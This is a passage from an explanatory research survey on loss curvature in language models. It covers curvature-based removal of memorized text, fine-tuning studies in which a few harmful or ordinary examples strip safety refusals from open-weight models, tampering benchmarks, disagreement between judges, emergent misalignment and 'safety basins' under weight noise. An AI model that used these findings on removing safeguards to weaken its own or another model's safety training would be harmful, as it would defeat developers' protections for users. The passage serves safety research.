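Merullo and colleagues ranked the components by their K-FAC curvature, kept the top ones that together made up 60 percent of the total curvature, and set the coefficients of the others to zero. They applied the edit to two of the three MLP matrices in layers 23, 24 and 25.

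The recitation test used 1,000 training passages that the model had memorized. The model saw 64 tokens of each passage and had to produce the next 48 exactly. Half of the passages were used to choose the layers and the cutoff, and the other half to test the result. A second test used 512 famous quotations, none of which were used to choose the settings.

Merullo and colleagues compared their edit with two others. BalancedSubnet is trained on examples of passages to forget and learns which weights to switch off. The other edit uses the singular value decomposition (SVD), which ranks a matrix's components by how strongly they amplify signals, without using the loss. The table also gives perplexity, the exponential of the average loss, on ordinary text.

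| Model | Passages recited exactly | Quotations recited exactly | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.9% | 99.9% | 19.0 |
| Curvature edit | 3.4% | 16.1% | 22.8 |
| SVD edit | 3.0% | 17.5% | 22.5 |
| BalancedSubnet | 6.0% | 60.0% | 23.6 |

The curvature edit almost eliminated exact recitation, even though it did not target particular passages. BalancedSubnet worked well on passages like those it had trained on but much less well on the quotations.

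The edit affected other abilities to very different degrees. On the benchmarks that Merullo and colleagues highlight, the edited model kept 95 to 106 percent of its original score in logical reasoning and 93 to 99 percent on questions that came with a source text, but only 74 to 86 percent on factual questions without a source and 66 to 74 percent in mathematics. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, accuracy fell from 78.0 to 64.8 percent without a source, but only from 76.0 to 72.0 percent with the relevant Wikipedia page in the prompt.

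In mathematics, the edit seems to have damaged calculation more than reasoning. On one word problem, the edited model wrote out the same steps as the original but added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. Its score on GSM8K, a benchmark of school-level word problems, fell from 67.5 to 44.7 percent. It also did much worse on some tasks in a reasoning benchmark, including counting objects, where its score fell from 62.4 to 39.6 percent. But its score on evaluating true-or-false expressions rose from 76.4 to 81.2 percent.

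The pattern among facts fits the mixture formula especially well. Accuracy on common types of fact, such as a country's largest city, changed by a few points at most, while accuracy on the chief executives of companies fell by 78 percent. The ranking of facts by frequency is approximate because it comes from an earlier model with different training data, but we would expect this pattern if rarely used facts depend on directions that contribute little to the average curvature.

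### Sharp for one passage, flat for the average

These results seem to conflict with earlier research, which found that memorized examples have unusually high curvature. High curvature makes sense for a single example. Reproducing a memorized passage word for word depends on precise weights, so a small change to them can make the model forget the passage and sharply increase its loss on that text.

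Merullo and colleagues resolve the conflict by pointing out that the sharp directions differ from one text to the next. In another invented example, a dataset has 100,000 texts, 1,000 of them memorized. Each memorized text has a curvature of 50 along its own direction, perpendicular to all the others, and every text has a curvature of 1 along one shared direction. Averaged over all texts, the shared direction still has a curvature of 1, but each memorized text's own direction has only 50/100,000 = 0.0005, so the shared direction now has the higher curvature.

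Contributions to the Fisher matrix can't be negative, so averaging dilutes the individual directions rather than cancelling them, although Merullo and colleagues write that they "largely cancel in the average". The difference matters when an edit changes many flat directions at once, because their small effects on the loss can add up. In this example, moving 0.3 along a single private direction adds about 0.00002 to the average loss. Moving 0.3 along each of the 1,000 private directions adds 0.0225, half as much as the same move along the shared direction.

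Measurements inside OLMo-2 support this account. At the input to the MLP in layer 22, memorized passages activated the flattest half of the eigenvectors 23 percent more strongly than other text did, while other text activated the stiffest tenth 26 percent more strongly than memorized passages did. Simple arithmetic also relied more on the flat end, and questions that came with a source text relied on it less. These differences roughly matched how much the edit hurt performance on each task.

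Rare directions may matter for different reasons in different tasks. In arithmetic, they might store memorized answers or a precise general method that the model uses only when it calculates. Merullo and colleagues could not tell which. The mixture formula applies either way, because both would have low average curvature if ordinary text seldom used them.

### The removed part was not free

Perplexity rose from 19.0 to 22.8, which corresponds to a rise of 0.18 in average loss, about eighty times the rise in the first invented example. Each removed component had low curvature, but together they held up to 40 percent of the estimated curvature in the edited matrices, so it is not surprising that removing them all at once had a non-negligible effect on average loss. *Understanding Memorization via Loss Curvature*, published by Merullo and colleagues' company, Goodfire, acknowledges that the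 edit "can be heavy-handed".

The experiment therefore shows that some behaviors are much more sensitive than others to the same edit, but it does not cleanly show that a behavior can vanish while the average loss stays the same. The edit removed nearly all exact recitation and a third of the score on word problems, but left most logical reasoning intact.

A further complication is that the SVD edit did about as well as the curvature edit on OLMo-2 7B without using any information about curvature. Merullo and colleagues suggest that the two rankings may overlap, because a weight matrix might amplify the most frequent signals most strongly, but they did not test this directly. In the smaller OLMo-2 1B, the curvature edit did better on the quotations, cutting exact recitation to 27.7 percent, compared with 39.6 percent for the SVD edit, at a similar perplexity.

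The evidence for curvature is stronger in an image classifier. Merullo and colleagues trained it with random labels on a tenth of its images, and it could learn those labels only by memorizing them. The curvature edit cut the share of these images given the memorized wrong label from 81.6 to 3.5 percent and raised the share given the true label from 10.5 to 66.5 percent. Accuracy on new images rose from 67.0 to 71.7 percent. The SVD edit removed just as much memorization, but the classifier then gave the true label for only 58.9 percent of the mislabeled images, and its accuracy on new images rose only to 67.8 percent. The flat directions in this classifier seem to have contained mostly things that made it less accurate.

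### From memorized text to refusals

Merullo and colleagues reported no results on refusals, and as of December 2026 nobody appears to have published a test of their edit on safety behavior. One could test it by removing the low-curvature components from a safety-trained model and comparing the fall in its refusal rate with the fall in its other abilities. The result is hard to predict because refusals are rare, like memorized passages, but apply to many different requests, like reasoning.

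Some later work instead uses flat directions to write new information into a model without disturbing the rest. *CrispEdit* (Ikram, Firouzkouhi and colleagues, 2026) estimated curvature on Wikipedia text, then trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on 3,000 facts, removing the part of each update that lay in high-curvature directions. The share of questions about these facts that the model answered acceptably rose from 2.1 to 80.5 percent, or to 57.4 percent when the prompt did not mark the text as a question to answer. Its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, stayed at 69.5 percent.

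This result shows more directly than the memorization edit that flat directions can decide specific behaviors, because general abilities barely changed. GSM8K rose from 73.5 to 76.0 percent, and the largest drop on any of the five benchmarks was three points. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same facts also left MMLU almost unchanged, at 69.3 percent, but it cut GSM8K to 50.0 percent, so a single broad benchmark can miss serious damage to other abilities.

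The projection protects only directions that matter for the chosen data. Wikipedia contains few harmful requests followed by refusals, so a direction that matters mainly for refusals could easily count as safe to change. None of the five benchmarks tests refusal, so it is unknown whether the edits weakened it.

Xiao and colleagues build the same dependence into their method. The user first chooses a preservation set, the data on which the model's behavior should stay the same. In one test, they tried to make Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct forget a tenth of what it had learned about a group of fictional authors. The probability it gave to the original answers fell from 99.2 to 6.5 percent, while its score on what it was supposed to keep went from 62.7 to 63.2.

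To check whether the choice of directions mattered, they also trained a smaller Llama model in only low-curvature, high-curvature or random directions, with the same number of dimensions each time. At every learning rate, the low-curvature version forgot more of the target knowledge and kept its other knowledge. At the highest learning rate, the other two versions lost general knowledge and still forgot less of the target knowledge. This makes it unlikely that the method works merely because it limits the number of directions.

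Low curvature did not always prevent side effects. When Xiao and colleagues made a model forget text from books, its exact recall fell from 99.7 to 11.6 percent, but its score on the book knowledge it was supposed to keep also fell, from 69.1 to 55.8. In the test with the fictional authors, the model's outputs on the retained data changed more than the quadratic formula predicted. Calculations like those in the invented examples are therefore useful for ranking directions but can underestimate the effects of real training.

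*The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (2026) measured refusals and found the opposite of what the flat-direction idea would suggest. It used activation steering, which adds a fixed vector to a model's internal signals as it writes and leaves the weights unchanged. Steering lowered one Qwen model's refusal rate from 78 percent to between 36 and 44 percent. Removing the part of the vector that lay in high-curvature directions raised the rate to between 88 and 98 percent, even though the vector hardly changed. A Llama model showed a similar pattern. In these tests, the damage to refusals came largely from a small, high-curvature component of the vector. But each rate is based on only 50 responses, and a high-curvature direction for internal signals need not correspond to one in weight space.

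Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, looked for a flat direction in the weights behind another safety problem. In emergent misalignment, fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code or reckless medical advice, makes a model behave badly on unrelated questions. A flat direction could explain why so little training has such broad effects. Nadaf took eight directions from the weight changes in published models with this problem and measured the curvature along them in the original 14-billion-parameter Qwen model.

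None of the directions was completely flat. The loss grew with the square of the distance moved along them, as it does at an ordinary minimum, and their total curvature was 6.92 times that of a matched set of random directions. This is evidence against the idea that emergent misalignment spreads along directions with no curvature at all. The directions could still be sloppy in the usual sense, because most random directions in a large model are very flat, and a direction with seven times their curvature could still curve far less than the few that dominate the average loss.

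## How little fine-tuning removes safety behavior, and do other abilities fall with it?

Fine-tuning on ten examples can be enough to remove much of a model's safety behavior. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7B-Chat on ten harmful requests with harmful answers. They tested the models on 330 other requests, in eleven categories that the companies' policies prohibit, and GPT-4 scored the harmfulness of each answer from 1 to 5. The share of answers that scored 5 rose from 1.8 to 88.8 percent for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3 to 50.0 percent for Llama-2. With a hundred examples, it reached 91.8 and 80.0 percent, respectively.

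Harmless data did less damage, but the damage was still large. Alpaca and Dolly are public collections of ordinary instructions and answers. One pass through Alpaca raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate from 5.5 to 31.8 percent and Llama-2's from 0.3 to 16.1 percent. One pass through Dolly raised them from 4.5 to 23.9 percent and from 0.6 to 12.1 percent. (GPT-3.5 Turbo's starting rate varies because each dataset came with its own system prompt, the standing instructions a model sees before the user's request.)

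### Newer models

Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues found the same weakness two years later in a small Llama 3.2 model and a Mistral model (*Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, 2025). After fine-tuning on either Alpaca or Dolly, both models fulfilled substantially more of 440 harmful requests from the SORRY-Bench benchmark. The damage was much smaller when the Llama model trained on its own answers to the same training questions, so the content of the data mattered. Models that take spoken input have the same problem. In *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026), fine-tuning on specially selected harmless audio raised the attack success rate from single digits to as high as 87.12 percent.

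*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest test of deliberate tampering. The researchers tried nine kinds of attack on 21 open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, and searched for the most damaging version of each attack. They measured harm with StrongREJECT, which runs from 0 to 1 and reflects whether the model complied and how specific and convincing its answer was. Every model scored above 0.74 under at least one attack, including five versions of Llama 3 that other researchers had hardened against tampering. However, some of these attacks don't change the weights, and a worst case found by searching is weak evidence of what ordinary fine-tuning does.

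Developers and governments agree that such safeguards are weak. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI brought refusals by its open-weight model, gpt-oss, close to zero with further training, though this was a well-resourced effort and not a small change. The UK AI Security Institute warns that safeguards can be "quickly and cheaply removed" from open-weight models. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) found that removing safeguards increased dangerous capabilities more in larger models, across Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 to 405 billion parameters.

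Harmless fine-tuning has a less consistent effect. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, a study for the Canadian AI Safety Institute, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) used LoRA to train four Llama and Qwen models on four tasks with checkable answers. For each of the sixteen combinations of model and task, they picked the version that was most accurate at its task, as a developer probably would. Harmful responses became more common in eleven combinations and less common in five. Most of the changes were only a few percentage points, but harmful responses from a four-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on school mathematics fell from 27.0 to 8.5 percent.

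### Why judges disagree

Part of this inconsistency comes from how researchers measure the ASR. Qi and colleagues compared a keyword judge, which only looks for refusal phrases, with their GPT-4 judge on the same answers from GPT-3.5 Turbo:

| Fine-tuning data | Keyword judge | GPT-4 judge |
|---|---|---|
| Ten harmful examples | 77.0% | 88.8% |
| Alpaca, one pass | 44.6% | 31.8% |

The keyword judge can be wrong in both directions. One fine-tuned model was asked for a scientific-sounding article linking vaccines to autism and wrote an article that found no link. The judge counted this as a successful attack because the answer contained no refusal phrase. Another answer gave harmful instructions but ended with a warning that the act was illegal, and the judge counted it as a refusal because of the warning.

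A model judge evaluates the answer together with the request, but the share of answers counted as harmful depends on the cutoff researchers choose. Qi and colleagues counted an answer as harmful only if it scored 5, although answers with explicitly prohibited content can also score 4 on their scale. Toxic-language filters are a poor substitute for a model judge because dangerous advice can be polite. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged only 10.3 percent of the answers from the model trained on ten harmful examples.

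Model judges can also label meaningless replies as unsafe. Vishnubhotla and colleagues found the two largest increases in replies judged unsafe in Qwen models trained on multiple-choice science questions, where the rates rose from 27.0 to 48.7 percent and from 6.8 to 35.8 percent. When they read the answers, they found that models trained this way often replied to harmful requests with a single letter. Their judge, Llama Guard, labeled many of these replies unsafe.

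A model can answer a dangerous question harmlessly by explaining the risks, so refusing and being harmless are different outcomes. Vishnubhotla and colleagues scored models trained on Alpaca with both Llama Guard, which detects harmful content, and the SORRY-Bench judge, which measures compliance. Compliance was generally higher than harmfulness, and in the smallest Llama model the two often moved in opposite directions as training continued. The difference between the judges may partly explain why Fraser and colleagues, who used the SORRY-Bench judge, found more consistent damage. Results also depended on the choice of questions. After training on school mathematics, the larger Llama model looked safer than the original on one set of harmful requests and less safe on another.

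Results also vary by chance. Fraser and colleagues repeated each training run with five random seeds, which change, for example, the order of the examples. In the most extreme case, models trained on the same data with the same settings fulfilled anywhere from 73 to 82 percent of the harmful requests, depending on the seed. A rise from 1.8 to 88.8 percent is far too large for any of these problems to explain, but a difference of a few points between two studies may not reflect a real difference between the models.

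### How much of the damage comes from poor training settings?

Kim, Kwak and colleagues argue in *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning* (2025) that much of the damage from harmless data is avoidable. They repeatedly fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on the same data, varying settings such as the learning rate. They detected refusals by keywords and measured general helpfulness with MT-Bench, which scores answers from 1 to 10.

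| Data and settings | ASR | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Dolly, standard | 16.0% | 4.46 |
| Dolly, best | 4.6% | 4.89 |
| Alpaca, standard | 18.5% | 4.98 |
| Alpaca, best | 8.1% | 4.67 |

If the original model's ASR was close to zero, as Qi and colleagues found on their own test, better settings prevented about 70 percent of the damage from Dolly and 55 percent of the damage from Alpaca. A third instruction dataset, ORCA, did almost no harm even without those settings. The model's ASR was 0.0 percent after training on 15,000 ORCA examples and 0.19 percent after 50,000, and its helpfulness scores were about as good as with Alpaca.

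Better settings also helped smaller models from other families. The ASR on ordinary harmful requests fell from 63.5 to 13.3 percent for a Qwen model trained on Dolly, and from 49.0 to 18.3 percent for a Phi model. The improvement was smaller on requests written to trick a model into complying, where the Llama model's ASR fell from 57.5 to 48.9 percent, although the original model may already have been vulnerable to some of these requests.

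Kim and colleagues also tested complex but harmless requests, and all three models did worse on them with the safer settings, a drawback that doesn't show up in the MT-Bench scores. For example, the Llama model's score fell from 80.5 to 74.8 percent. Some of the improvement in safety might therefore come from a general reluctance to answer.

Calling the harmful settings mistakes is a little misleading. Qi and colleagues followed Meta's official recipe when they trained Llama-2 on Alpaca, and its harmfulness rate still rose to 16.1 percent. A developer who checks only accuracy on the new task would have no reason to look for safer settings. Someone who wants to remove the safeguards can look for less safe settings, as Hossain and colleagues did in their tests. So Kim and colleagues' result can help careful developers, but it doesn't make open-weight models resistant to attack.

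### Do other abilities fall too?

General ability usually falls less than safety does, and sometimes hardly at all. In the tests by Hossain and colleagues, every model exceeded 0.74 on StrongREJECT while losing no more than a tenth of its score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU knowledge test. They set this limit because, without it, some models looked even more harmful but had lost much of the ability that would make their answers dangerous. Wallace and colleagues found that OpenAI's model could keep its scores on benchmarks such as GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, after it stopped refusing.

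Full fine-tuning on harmless data can damage both safety behavior and other abilities. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on a hundred Alpaca examples raised its attack success rate from 6.2 to 75.4 percent and cut its MMLU score from 68.6 to 55.0 percent. These changes are hard to compare directly because guessing alone gives about 25 percent on MMLU. The part of the model's MMLU score above that level fell by 31 percent, while the share of harmful requests it handled safely fell by 74 percent. For Qwen2.5-7B, the corresponding losses were 9 and 61 percent.

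LoRA separated the loss of safety from the loss of knowledge more clearly. Neither model was less safe after training on the same hundred examples. After 5,000 examples, the Llama model's attack success rate was 44.8 percent, but its MMLU score had fallen only to 65.3 percent. This is strong evidence that safety can deteriorate without a comparable loss of knowledge.

Refusals are clearly more fragile than general knowledge in these experiments, but this doesn't show that safety is uniquely fragile. Most of the comparisons set one specific behavior against a broad test, and other specific abilities can also fail while broad scores hold steady. School mathematics failed in this way when Ikram and colleagues used ordinary fine-tuning to teach a model new facts. A fair test would compare refusals with many other narrow skills under the same training.

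A model also needs some ability to give harmful answers. As GPT-3.5 Turbo trained longer on Alpaca, its harmfulness rate fell from 31.8 percent after one pass to 23.0 percent after five. Qi and colleagues suggest that the model had overfitted to the training data and become worse at answering harmful requests. A falling ASR can therefore mean a model has become less capable rather than safer.

### What counts as a small change?

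A change can be small because it uses few examples, takes few training steps, alters few weights, or moves the weights a short distance. The experiments mostly report the number of examples, but the theory of sloppy directions is about how far the weights move.

Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2 on ten examples for only five steps. A run with few examples can still take many steps, though, because it can repeat them. The number of steps that safety survives also depends on the kind of safety. Refusals only keep a model from using knowledge it already has. The University of Oxford (2025) describes a model that never learned certain dangerous knowledge, because researchers had filtered it out of the original training data. This safeguard withstood 10,000 steps of training aimed at breaking it.

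LoRA typically trains fewer than 1 percent as many numbers as the model has weights, but the product of its two thin matrices can change every entry of a large weight matrix. It therefore restricts the kind of change that fine-tuning can make without confining it to a few weights. Other research looks for individual weights that matter for refusals, and *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) summarizes some of it as placing safety in "sparse parameter regions".

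Distance depends on the size and number of the steps, and on whether they point the same way. AdamW, the method Qi and colleagues used for Llama-2, moves each weight by roughly the learning rate α at each step, almost regardless of how large the gradient is. After T steps, the distance that n weights have moved together is therefore at most about

αT√n.

This formula doesn't include the number of examples. To judge whether the result is small, one can divide it by the norm of the weights (the square root of the sum of their squares).

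Of these groups, only Kim and colleagues plot ASR against distance from the original model. Models that had moved farther tended to have a higher ASR, but distance alone doesn't seem to explain the damage. L2 regularization, which in this kind of training usually penalizes movement away from the starting weights, reduced the ASR only from 16.0 to 14.4 percent on Dolly and made no difference on Alpaca.

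They also added random noise to the weights. Safety disappeared when the noise had a standard deviation of 0.004 per weight, while helpfulness declined more slowly. Across seven billion weights, noise of that size moves the model a distance of about 335. If a typical weight has a size of about 0.02, the norm of the whole model is about 1,700, so the noise moved the weights by about a fifth of their norm. The distance scale in Kim and colleagues' plot of fine-tuned models runs only to about 6, or 0.4 percent of the norm. If both measurements cover all the weights of the same model, fine-tuning damaged safety after moving the weights less than a fiftieth as far as the noise did.

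## Why does random weight noise leave safety intact when fine-tuning does not?

Random noise moves a model's weights a little in every direction, so almost none of the movement is in the few directions that refusals depend on most. Fine-tuning follows a gradient, so it can move the weights a much shorter distance with a far larger share of the movement in those directions. This explanation fits the experiments fairly well, but noise does more harm than the earliest results suggested, and other abilities tolerate it too.

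### The safety basin

Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, introduced the term "safety basin" for the region around a safety-trained model within which random weight changes leave its refusal rate almost unchanged. They studied four open-weight chat models with seven or eight billion parameters: Llama 2, Llama 3, Mistral and Vicuna. Their procedure was as follows:

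1. Draw a random number for every weight from a normal distribution. Together, these numbers form a random direction.
2. Rescale the numbers in each layer so that their norm equals the norm of that layer's weights.
3. Add α times the result to the model. With α = 0.1, every layer moves by 10 percent of its own norm.
4. Give the altered model 80 harmful requests from a benchmark called AdvBench, and count the answers that contain no refusal phrase.
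5. Repeat for 20 steps of α between −0.5 and 0.5.

Without the rescaling, the same noise would be a much larger relative change for a layer with small weights than for one with large weights.

In all four models, the ASR stayed close to its original level near α = 0 and then jumped, almost like a step function. Peng and colleagues still found the basin when they moved the weights along two random directions at once, used Llama Guard 2 to judge the answers, or switched to the policy-based requests from Qi and colleagues. A 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model had a wider basin than the 7-billion-parameter one.

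Outside the basin, a high ASR does not always mean harmful answers. Peng and colleagues printed some of Llama 2's answers at different points along one random direction. At α = −0.25, the model correctly added up a company's spending over two years. It also began a tutorial on computer viruses instead of refusing, although the tutorial's opening advice was to identify the needs of the people you are trying to help. At α = 0.25, it refused to write the tutorial but called the spending question unclear. At −0.5 and 0.5, it produced gibberish, which still counts toward the ASR. The text stayed fluent up to about 0.4 in either direction, so there is a band in which the model writes normally and no longer refuses. It is less clear how much of what it writes there is dangerous.

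### Noise is not harmless

More recent measurements show safety eroding before it collapses. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned but Fragile*, added random noise to all the weights of two chat models and scored the answers with three judges: Llama Guard 3, a search for refusal phrases, and a classifier from HarmBench, another collection of harmful requests.

| Model | Perplexity | HarmBench judge | Llama Guard 3 | Refusal phrases |
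|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, original | 8.3 | 10.7% | 8.3% | 13.3% |
| Llama-3-8B, noisy | 20.8 | 16.7% | 22.3% | 28.3% |
| Qwen2-7B, original | 7.6 | 29.7% | 30.7% | 33.3% |
| Qwen2-7B, noisy | 22.1 | 24.9% | 39.0% | 39.9% |

Noise made the Llama model less safe according to all three judges, but the size of the effect differed between them. For the Qwen model, the HarmBench judge flagged fewer harmful answers after the noise, while the other two flagged more. The judges' scores differed more when Liu and colleagues gave the Llama model extra safety training and then added even stronger noise. Its perplexity reached 63.6, and its attack success rate was 11.3, 38.0 or 32.3 percent, depending on the judge.

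The noise in the table eroded general ability as well as safety, cutting the Llama model's average accuracy on eleven ordinary tasks from 67.8 to 59.9 percent. Half as much noise still raised its ASR by four points, as scored by the HarmBench judge, but it also lowered accuracy by almost three points. Peng and colleagues might have missed a four-point rise, which is about three of their 80 requests. The floor of the basin is therefore probably not quite flat. Still, random noise does not remove most refusals while leaving general ability nearly intact, as fine-tuning on a few harmful examples can.

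Noise can even make a model safer. Peng and colleagues tried six prompts that other researchers had designed to trick Llama 2 into complying with harmful requests. Four worked on the original model, but fewer worked on some copies with slight noise added to the weights. This makes sense if such prompts depend on the exact weights, though six prompts are too few to conclude much.

### Scoring the basin

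Peng and colleagues proposed a score called VISAGE (volumetric index for safety alignment guided by explanation) to predict how well a model's safety will survive fine-tuning. For a single random direction, it is

VISAGE = average of [100 − ASR(α)], for α spread evenly between −0.5 and 0.5,

where the average leaves out any point with an ASR of 100 percent. They repeat this for three random directions and take the mean. A higher score is supposed to mean a safer model.

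Because the score leaves out points where the ASR is 100 percent, it can rise when a model becomes less safe. Suppose a model's ASR is zero for α between −0.1 and 0.1, which is a fifth of the range. If the ASR is 95 percent everywhere else, the score is 0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × 5 = 24. If it is 100 percent everywhere else, those points drop out and the score is 100. Taken literally, the formula measures the depth of a basin and can ignore its width. Peng and colleagues describe it as an average depth and leave measures of width to future work, but width seems more relevant to how far the weights can safely move.

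The evidence that VISAGE predicts fine-tuning risk comes mainly from two models:

| Model | VISAGE | ASR before | After 10 harmful examples | After 50 | After 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 85.3 | 0.2% | 85.2% | 90.2% | 95.4% |
| Vicuna 7B | 73.3 | 2.5% | 89.2% | 94.0% | 96.7% |

The model with the higher score was slightly safer each time, but with only two models, a random score would have an even chance of ordering them correctly. Both lost nearly all their safety, and the gap between them was never more than four points. A simpler explanation for the gap is that Vicuna's developers started from a version of Llama 2 without safety training. The same Vicuna model also has a score of 77.4 elsewhere in the paper, a third of the way from its score here to Llama 2's.

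A model's VISAGE score also depends on its system prompt, not just its weights. Removing the system prompt from an older Mistral model cut its score from 74.1 to 20.8. *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning* (2025) nevertheless uses VISAGE to compare ways of protecting a Qwen model during fine-tuning, and reports the highest score, 56.1, for its own method. This comparison shows which model best tolerates random noise, but another model may better tolerate further fine-tuning.

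Peng and colleagues attribute the loss of safety to fine-tuning moving the model out of the safety basin. They saved Llama 2 after each of five passes through 100 harmful examples and plotted its path on a map of the ASR. The model moved steadily out of the safe region. When they mixed in 100 examples of safe behavior, it stayed inside, with an ASR of 0.2 percent. They drew this map along the directions in which fine-tuning had moved the weights, not along random ones. The map therefore shows that the safe region ends nearby in a harmful direction, but not why it extends much farther in a random one.

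### Do other abilities have basins too?

Peng and colleagues concluded that the basin shape is "unique to the safety of LLM". Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, found basins for general knowledge, mathematics and coding as well. The two groups used different methods:

| | Peng and colleagues | Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
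| Noise | Scaled to each layer's norm | Same standard deviation for every weight |
| Models tested on other abilities | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and an 8B Mistral model |
| Tests of other abilities | Three MMLU subjects | MMLU, GSM8K and HumanEval, a coding benchmark |
| Result | Scores change gradually | Scores stay level, then collapse |

Chen and colleagues have the stronger evidence on this point because they tested more models and a wider range of abilities. Peng and colleagues' scores also look noisy. Their model scored highest in abstract algebra at α = 0.2, but moving every layer by a fifth of its norm in a random direction is unlikely to have improved its algebra.

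In Chen and colleagues' experiments with the Llama and Qwen models, the safety basin was about as wide as the general-knowledge basin, while the coding basin was narrower. In the Mistral model, the safety basin was much narrower than the general-knowledge basin. Safety is therefore not always the first ability to fail under random noise, and how well an ability withstands noise is a poor guide to how well it withstands fine-tuning.

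Part of the basin shape comes from the scoring. Chen and colleagues found basins mainly when models had to write an answer that was either right or wrong, while scores based on the probability of the correct answer changed smoothly. A pass-or-fail score hides gradual changes until they flip an answer, which is one reason a basin can have a flat floor and a steep edge. But they argue that scoring is not the whole explanation, because models inside the basin often worded their answers differently and still reached the same result. The basins also became clearer and wider in larger models, whereas a Qwen model with half a billion parameters had a smooth landscape.

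### Cliffs in chosen directions

Random directions show what usually happens when the weights move, but an attacker can choose the direction. Chen and colleagues searched for the most damaging direction by using gradient steps to increase the model's loss as much as possible, while keeping the total change the same length as a random one. When they moved the weights along this direction, scores dropped sharply for every model and every ability they tested. The scores were already at their worst at the smallest distance plotted, so the drop must begin before that point, but the experiment does not show where.

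This is weak evidence about safety in particular, because the models lost their other abilities at the same time. Real fine-tuning is more informative because it can be selective. Chen and colleagues therefore took the weight changes from three kinds of fine-tuning of Qwen 2.5 7B, stretched or shrank each to the same length as the random noise, and tested points along the way:

- Further training by Qwen's own developers, probably on data similar to the original, produced a basin much like the random one.
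- One pass through Alpaca produced a narrower basin with sharper sides.
- Ten steps on harmful AdvBench examples produced a rapid collapse in safety, while general knowledge, mathematics and coding held up.

In this experiment, the damage from harmful fine-tuning was largely confined to safety, although Chen and colleagues write in their abstract that such fine-tuning rapidly degrades a model's "capabilities". They observed that the model quickly learned to begin its answers with "Sure, here is". Moving the weights in the harmful direction therefore caused a sharp drop in refusals but affected everything else about as much as moving them in a random direction, which makes the loss of safety much harder to dismiss as general damage.

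Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AsFT*, measured how far the safe region extends in two particular directions. The alignment direction runs from the developer's base model to its safety-trained version. The harmful direction is the weight change from fine-tuning on harmful data. They recorded the largest movement that kept each model safe:

| Model | Alignment direction | Harmful direction | Ratio |
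|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 0.1287 | 0.0099 | 13 |
| Qwen 2 | 0.6594 | 0.0149 | 44 |
| Gemma 2 | 0.3069 | 0.0046 | 67 |

Yang and colleagues call this a narrow safety basin. The harmful direction is predictably dangerous, since it comes from training the model to give harmful answers. The size of the difference shows that a single width describes a basin poorly.

### Why a random step misses

The geometry of spaces with billions of dimensions explains how a wide basin and a nearby cliff can exist together. Take a random direction of length 1 in a space with n dimensions. The squares of its n components add up to 1, and no component is special, so each square is 1/n on average. The expected share of the squared length that lies in any fixed set of k perpendicular directions is therefore k/n. For a model with seven billion weights and, say, 100 directions to which refusals are sensitive,

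k/n = 100 / 7,000,000,000 ≈ 1.4 × 10⁻⁸,

or about 1.4 parts in 100 million. The square root of this is 0.00012, which is roughly how far a random step of length 1 moves the weights within the sensitive directions. A random step must be about 8,400 times as long as a perfectly aimed one to move them equally far there.

The effect on the loss is even more lopsided, because the quadratic formula squares the distance. For a random step of length r, the expected increase in loss at a minimum is

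½ r² × (λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λₙ) / n,

which is half the squared distance times the average curvature. Suppose the loss on refusals has a curvature of 50 along each of the 100 sensitive directions and zero along all the others. A step of length 1 along a sensitive direction then raises this loss by 25, while a random step of the same length raises it by an average of 0.00000036. Random noise therefore cannot distinguish a model with a few extremely stiff directions from a model with none, unless the noise is very large.

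In Kim and colleagues' experiments, the noise that destroyed safety moved the weights at least fifty times as far as fine-tuning did. That is far less than the 8,400 times expected if fine-tuning moved the weights only along 100 sensitive directions. With 100 such directions, a ratio of fifty would mean that only about 0.6 percent of the length of the fine-tuning step lay within them. If the whole step lay within sensitive directions, there would have to be about 2.8 million of them, which is still only 0.04 percent of the total. These estimates are rough because they assume that noise harms safety only by moving the weights in those directions, whereas noise this strong also damages the rest of the model.

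Testing more random directions does not solve the problem. Chen and colleagues established with 99 percent confidence that more than 90 percent of random directions leave Qwen 2.5 7B's safety score unchanged when the noise has a standard deviation of 0.01 per weight. Testing 44 random directions and finding no change in any of them is enough for this claim, because 0.9 to the power of 44 is just under 0.01. But fine-tuning does not draw its direction at random, and a random sample, however large, would practically never include a direction with even 0.6 percent of its length in a given set of 100 directions.

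The same geometry suggests that random noise would not repair a model after harmful training, because it is just as unlikely to push the weights back along the sensitive directions. *HarmRLVR* (2025) reports results that fit this. The original model had an attack success rate of 2.5 percent and a wide basin, but after harmful training the rate was high across the whole range of random weight changes.

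### Is the danger at right angles to safety training?

Yang and colleagues explain the dangerous directions differently. They found that the harmful direction is almost perpendicular to the alignment direction, with a cosine similarity of about 0.0006, and concluded that movement perpendicular to the alignment direction endangers safety.

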